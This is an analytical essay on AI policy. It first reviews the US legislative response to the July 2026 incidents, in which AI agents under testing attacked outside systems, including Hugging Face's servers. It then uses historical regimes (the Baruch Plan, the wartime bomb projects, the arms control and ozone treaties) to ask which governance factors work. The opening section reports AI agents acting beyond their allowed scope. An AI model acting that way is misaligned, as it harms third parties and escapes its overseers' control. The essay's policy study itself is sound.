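The July 2026 incidents, in which AI agents attacked outside systems during tests, are the best evidence so far on whether AI accidents act as focusing events. Several laws that people might credit to them were already under way. The European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act in August 2026, on a timetable set years earlier. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act date from 2025. Illinois's SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, dates from 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers.

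The clearest response was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But the bill might not have covered the attack that inspired it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems offered to other parties and to incidents outside "structured testing", while the attack began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model.

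Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other bills that followed, with proposals to let victims of AI hacking sue developers and operators, to set security standards for agents, and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

Some of this activity was not a response to the attacks. The FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports, grew out of a draft from June. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Sources told Semafor that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

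States did pass AI laws that autumn, but the most prominent ones dealt with other dangers. California required chatbot developers to assess risks to children, and New York banned companion chatbots from flattering children or claiming to have emotions, according to Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports more than 1,800 AI bills in state legislatures by July, so some would probably have passed that autumn anyway.

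By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main AI safety bills. Democrats had won both chambers in November, and a new House caucus on AI safety had more than two dozen members (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are short of the 60 votes most bills need, and President Trump can veto any that pass. Supporters of federal rules also disagree about whether those rules should replace stricter state laws. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but that figure combines concerns about rogue agents and electricity bills.

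The incidents have therefore affected what Congress discusses more clearly than what it enacts. The lack of deaths doesn't rule out a law, since the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 killed no one directly but still broke a long deadlock over oil-pollution rules. Five months is also too soon to call the response a failure, because the Federal Aviation Act came more than two years after the Grand Canyon collision. If Congress passes a law, a requirement to report accidents during a company's own tests would be better evidence that the incidents influenced it than a requirement for audits, because audits were already in the June draft.

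## Comparing governance regimes and finding which ones worked

Some laws, such as the Steamboat Act of 1838, do little good. Anyone who wants to govern AI by copying a past governance regime (the rules, institutions and checks that together governed a technology) therefore has to know whether the regime worked and why. Researchers have several ways to find this out from a few cases, but all of them work poorly when the cases differ in many ways at once.

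### Mill's methods and the shortage of cases

In 1843, John Stuart Mill described two ways of finding a cause. The method of agreement is to compare several cases with the same outcome and look for the one thing they share. If the treaties on chemical weapons and on ozone both worked, and all they have in common is that governments could count the chemicals, then that is probably why they worked. The method of difference is to compare two cases that differ in their outcome and in only one other way. Mill doubted that either method could settle political questions, because an outcome can have several causes and no two countries differ in only one respect.

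Six yes-or-no factors can combine in 2^6, or 64, ways, and nobody has 64 comparable regimes. With few cases, coincidences are also common. Suppose someone compares four technologies on six factors that have nothing to do with success, each as likely to be present as absent. A given factor has a 1 in 16 chance of matching the outcome in all four cases, so the chance that at least one factor does is:

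1 − (15/16)^6 = 0.32

With seven cases the chance falls to 5 per cent, but it rises back to 32 per cent if the researcher tries 50 factors before settling on a list. The cases also aren't independent. The diplomats who wrote the chemical weapons treaty, for instance, knew the weaknesses of the earlier biological weapons treaty.

### The same questions, and two kinds of evidence

In 1979 the political scientist Alexander George proposed "structured, focused comparison", in which a researcher writes a list of questions in advance and asks the same ones about every case. This stops a writer from crediting inspectors in one case and industry in the next, according to which makes the better story. AI Impacts drew up such a list for past efforts to prevent a future danger. The questions are how well each effort fits that description, whether it succeeded and, if not, how it failed. So far, AI Impacts'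 collection of cases answers only the first question, which suggests that the method takes a lot of work.

In process tracing, the researcher follows the chain of events within one case, from the supposed cause to the outcome, and asks what evidence each rival explanation would have left. In political science, a hoop test is one that an explanation must pass, and a smoking gun is evidence that nearly proves the explanation. This table uses invented numbers and assumes the explanation is 50 per cent likely at the start.

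| | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the explanation if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

Failing a hoop test nearly rules out an explanation, but passing one barely helps it. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports an explanation, though a historian who searches the archives for it and finds nothing has learned little. Process tracing helps with the shortage of cases because one case can contain many pieces of evidence. But it can't show that the same cause would work elsewhere, and it gets difficult when several causes were each strong enough to produce the outcome.

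### The Baruch Plan of 1946

The failed attempt to put atomic energy under international control illustrates that difficulty. In March 1946, consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspections alone wouldn't be enough, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, while countries kept their power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs last.

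President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Before presenting it, Baruch removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and left mining to private companies. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

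Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a ban under which all atomic bombs would be destroyed within three months, when only the United States had any. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines why the talks failed. Baruch negotiated badly. He made the veto his main issue, although Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that it would hardly matter, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch had also told the American public that the veto was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

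But Baruch's terms could have caused the failure only if Stalin would have accepted milder ones. This condition is a hoop test, and most of the evidence suggests it wasn't met. Historians believe Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb from August 1945, and he opposed foreign inspections on Soviet soil. The milder plan also let the United States keep its bombs until the end and set no date for it to stop making them.

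It is unclear whether Stalin's refusal caused the failure. About forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. This supports blaming Stalin, but it is an old man's memory, and Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up atomic weapons either. His remark is therefore also evidence that the Americans were unwilling. Both countries continued their bomb programmes during the talks, which proves little about either side.

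American support for the plan was weak. The army was shrinking, and many officials saw the bomb as the only way to defend Europe. They also saw no need to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956.

Inspection would have been a problem even if both governments had been willing. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have learned where to bomb the Soviet programme, and several American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a weapon. The United States also had reason to hide the size of its arsenal, which was only 13 bombs at the end of 1947. Wallace compared Soviet secrecy about research and uranium to two cards in the Russians' hand, which Baruch was asking them to show before the Americans decided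 whether to keep playing.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough. Better policymaking probably wouldn't have saved the plan. They think saving it would have taken something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, or two powers of equal strength. If they are right, we can't tell from this case which cause mattered most, because the plan would probably have failed even if any one of them had been absent. Their conclusion warrants caution because hindsight can make a failure look inevitable, and because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

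Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as a single observation and draw their lessons from how people behaved during it rather than from the result. Their most useful lesson is that a plan normally seen as naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and people feel that ordinary politics has failed. Support for such a plan may be shallow, though, and some of it cynical. They do not conclude that international control of AI would fail. Compliance would be harder to verify for AI than for nuclear weapons, and AI's military value may never level off, whereas that of nuclear weapons does once a country can survive an attack and retaliate. But in 2021 they thought the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had less directly opposed interests.

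A blog post, Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), tentatively suggests that partial measures are more feasible than one powerful authority, and notes that a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957. This comparison resembles Mill's method of difference, but too much else had changed by then. Stalin was dead and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, so the agency's modest powers may not be why governments accepted it.

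### Secrecy, spies and Szilard

The wartime bomb projects offer a better comparison, because the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all worked on the same problem at the same time. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) calls this something of a natural experiment. Britain was ahead of the United States on theory in 1941, but only the United States committed on a huge scale, spending more than 100 times as much in the last three years of its programme as in the previous three.

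Ord found that secrecy gained the Americans little time. Important ideas leaked from the American and British programmes roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. The secrecy was itself a clue, because Soviet scientists noticed that the names of leading physicists were disappearing from American journals. Hiroshima revealed one of the most valuable secrets, that a bomb was possible, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme.

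Ord cites estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* likewise concludes that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the country could have built one without it within a few years. Ord acknowledges that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully, so he has one case rather than five on this point. Some evidence also suggests that leaks matter less than people fear. American scientists openly published their discovery of neptunium, a step towards the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet programme overlooked the article for three years.

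Leo Szilard, who wrote the 1939 letter that Einstein signed, has a reputation for foreseeing nuclear weapons and reducing the danger. Katja Grace checked this story for MIRI, an AI safety research institute. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her conclusions and notes that nobody had separately vetted them. Szilard did predict that a chain reaction could produce a bomb, and he patented the idea secretly in 1934. It isn't clear whether he wanted to hide it or to interest the military, but the patent did neither. He also persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results, but this ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie published his in 1939, and several countries then started nuclear programmes. Szilard probably slowed the German project a little, but it fell far behind for other reasons.

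Grace also doubts that the Einstein letter led to the Manhattan Project. It led Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium, but the committee doesn't appear to have caused the later acceleration. Process tracing is most useful in cases like this, where a step between the supposed cause and its effect is missing. Ord's history supports her. When the British sent over a report on how to build a bomb, the committee's head filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, had to fly to America to find out why nobody had replied.

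### RAND's four technologies

In a RAND study, Vermeer compared four technologies using the same characteristics for each. A "dual use" technology has both civilian and military uses.

| | Security or safety risks | Dual use | Costly to compete in | Controllable physical assets | Vermeer's verdict on governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly successful |
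| Internet | No | Yes | Less over time | Yes | Mostly successful |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No | A cautionary tale |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes | Success in 1975, failure in 2018 |

Vermeer's conclusions depend on how AI turns out. If it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical resources that governments can monitor, parts of nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to the private sector, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but cheap, he recommends governing it more like genetic engineering, where scientists and trusted public bodies agreed on rules, and warns against repeating the encryption controls.

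This sensibly avoids treating AI as one thing, but the same model can move from one scenario to another. For example, the nuclear approach suits a leading model during training, but not after its developer publishes the weights.

Vermeer chose these four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and partly because they differ from one another. This works for checking popular analogies, but it leaves out obscure regimes that could help show what makes governance work. Only encryption lacked controllable physical assets, so the comparison has just one case of governance without them. Businesses also fought the encryption controls, which could explain their failure equally well. The internet's success is different because its early governors were trying to help a network grow, not to contain a danger. Vermeer also deliberately excluded biological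 weapons from genetic engineering, which is why genetic engineering has a "no" under dual use.

The two episodes in genetic engineering are more informative than the comparison between technologies. Scientists kept to the restrictions they had agreed at Asilomar in 1975. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies from embryos he had edited. The editing broke his country's rules, and other researchers had known about it and not stopped him, even though laboratories and embryos were still physical things that someone could control. Vermeer argues that agreement had become harder because more people had a stake and the dispute was now about ethics as well as safety. So being able to control the physical materials doesn't seem to be enough unless people are willing to do it.

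RAND's later work with the Long Run Institute, *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025), had a different aim. It describes a one-day workshop in June 2024 for 12 people, including business leaders and two former members of Congress. They read two scenarios in which AI had made life much better by 2045, and worked backwards to the policies that might have led there. They also read three histories, about machines that replaced workers, electricity and productivity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. Lempert and colleagues think the histories made the discussion both more imaginative and more realistic. The exercise could not show which past regimes worked. It also had no comparison group without the histories, and Lempert and colleagues recommend designing future workshops to test whether history helps.

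### Seven regimes and two definitions of success

A wider comparison needs a definition of success before anyone looks at the results. Here, a regime worked if, for about 20 years, the thing it restricted stayed much rarer than it probably would have been without the regime. The dates show when each regime took effect. A substitute is something safer that does the same job.

| Regime | Agreed harm | Countable inputs | Actors | Substitutes | Verification | Private interest |
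|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation (1970) | Yes | Uranium, plutonium | Few suppliers | Protection by an ally | Inspections | Limited |
| Chemical weapons (1997) | Yes | Listed chemicals | Thousands of plants | Other weapons | Inspections | In favour |
| Biological weapons (1975) | Yes | No, germs multiply | Any good laboratory | Other weapons | None | Wary of inspections |
| Ozone (1989) | Yes | Tonnes produced | Few producers | Yes | Reports, air samples | Against, then in favour |
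| Civil aviation safety (1947) | Yes | Registered aircraft | Few makers, many airlines | Safer designs | Audits, investigations | In favour |
| Genetic engineering (1976) | Among scientists | Laboratories, grants | Few laboratories | Weakened bacteria | Review committees | Small at first |
| Encryption (1970s to 2000) | No | No | Anyone with a computer | No | Little | Against |
| AI in 2026 | Disputed | Chips, but not copies | Few developers, many users | No | Little | Divided |

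The scores change a great deal under stricter definitions.

| Regime | Did the restricted thing stay rarer? | A stricter test | Result of the stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | Yes, nine nuclear states | No member cheats | Failed in Iraq and North Korea |
| Chemical weapons | Yes, members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023 | No member uses them | Failed in Syria |
| Biological weapons | Unclear | No member cheats | Failed in the Soviet Union |
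| Ozone | Yes, about 99 per cent phased out | No banned production | Failed for a few years in China |
| Civil aviation safety | Yes, far fewer crashes per flight | No aircraft bombs a city | Failed |
| Genetic engineering | Probably | Nobody makes an edited baby | Failed in 2018 |
| Encryption | Partly, among ordinary users | Determined users can't get it | Failed |

The test for aviation is reasonable because some people before 1945 wanted international control of aircraft specifically to prevent bombing. Zaidi and Dafoe consider those proposals the closest parallel to the atomic ones. Genetic engineering gets only a "probably" because the early experiments turned out to be safer than scientists had feared, so the rules may have had little harm to prevent. Every regime fails its stricter test, so those tests can't separate good regimes from bad ones. They are still a useful warning to anyone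 who would consider a single AI catastrophe unacceptable.

### Which factors hold up

Under the main definition, the five regimes with the best results all had something officials could count and some way to check it. Biological weapons and encryption had neither. The two factors nearly always appear together, so the table can't separate their effects.

Of the cases in the table, chemical and biological weapons come closest to meeting the conditions for Mill's method of difference. Nearly every government condemns both, but only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The Soviet Union signed the biological treaty and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Under the chemical treaty, investigators established that Syria's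 government had carried out several attacks after joining, though it suffered few consequences. So inspectors seem to make cheating harder to hide, but not to prevent it. Even this comparison isn't clean, because the chemical treaty came after the Cold War.

The ozone treaty provides stronger evidence from inside a single case. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising instead of falling. Air samples from South Korea and Japan helped them trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon dropped. That sequence would be hard to explain if monitoring had made no difference.

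The other factors have weaker support. Biological weapons show that agreement about the harm isn't enough. Agreement may still be necessary, but the only case that clearly lacked it, encryption, also lacked almost every other factor. Having few actors helps but isn't essential, since chemical inspectors deal with thousands of plants. The case for substitutes rests mostly on ozone. Industry opposition seems to have been damaging for encryption, but DuPont's eventual support for the ozone limits shows that a company can change its position when it has something else to sell.

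While an AI model is in training, its inputs can be counted and few actors are involved, but published weights are much more like encryption. At every stage, people disagree about AI's worst harms, and there is no safer substitute. A legislature can't create agreement or invent a substitute, but it can require verification. For example, it could give inspectors access to developers' computing records and safety tests, much as chemical companies already let inspectors into their plants.
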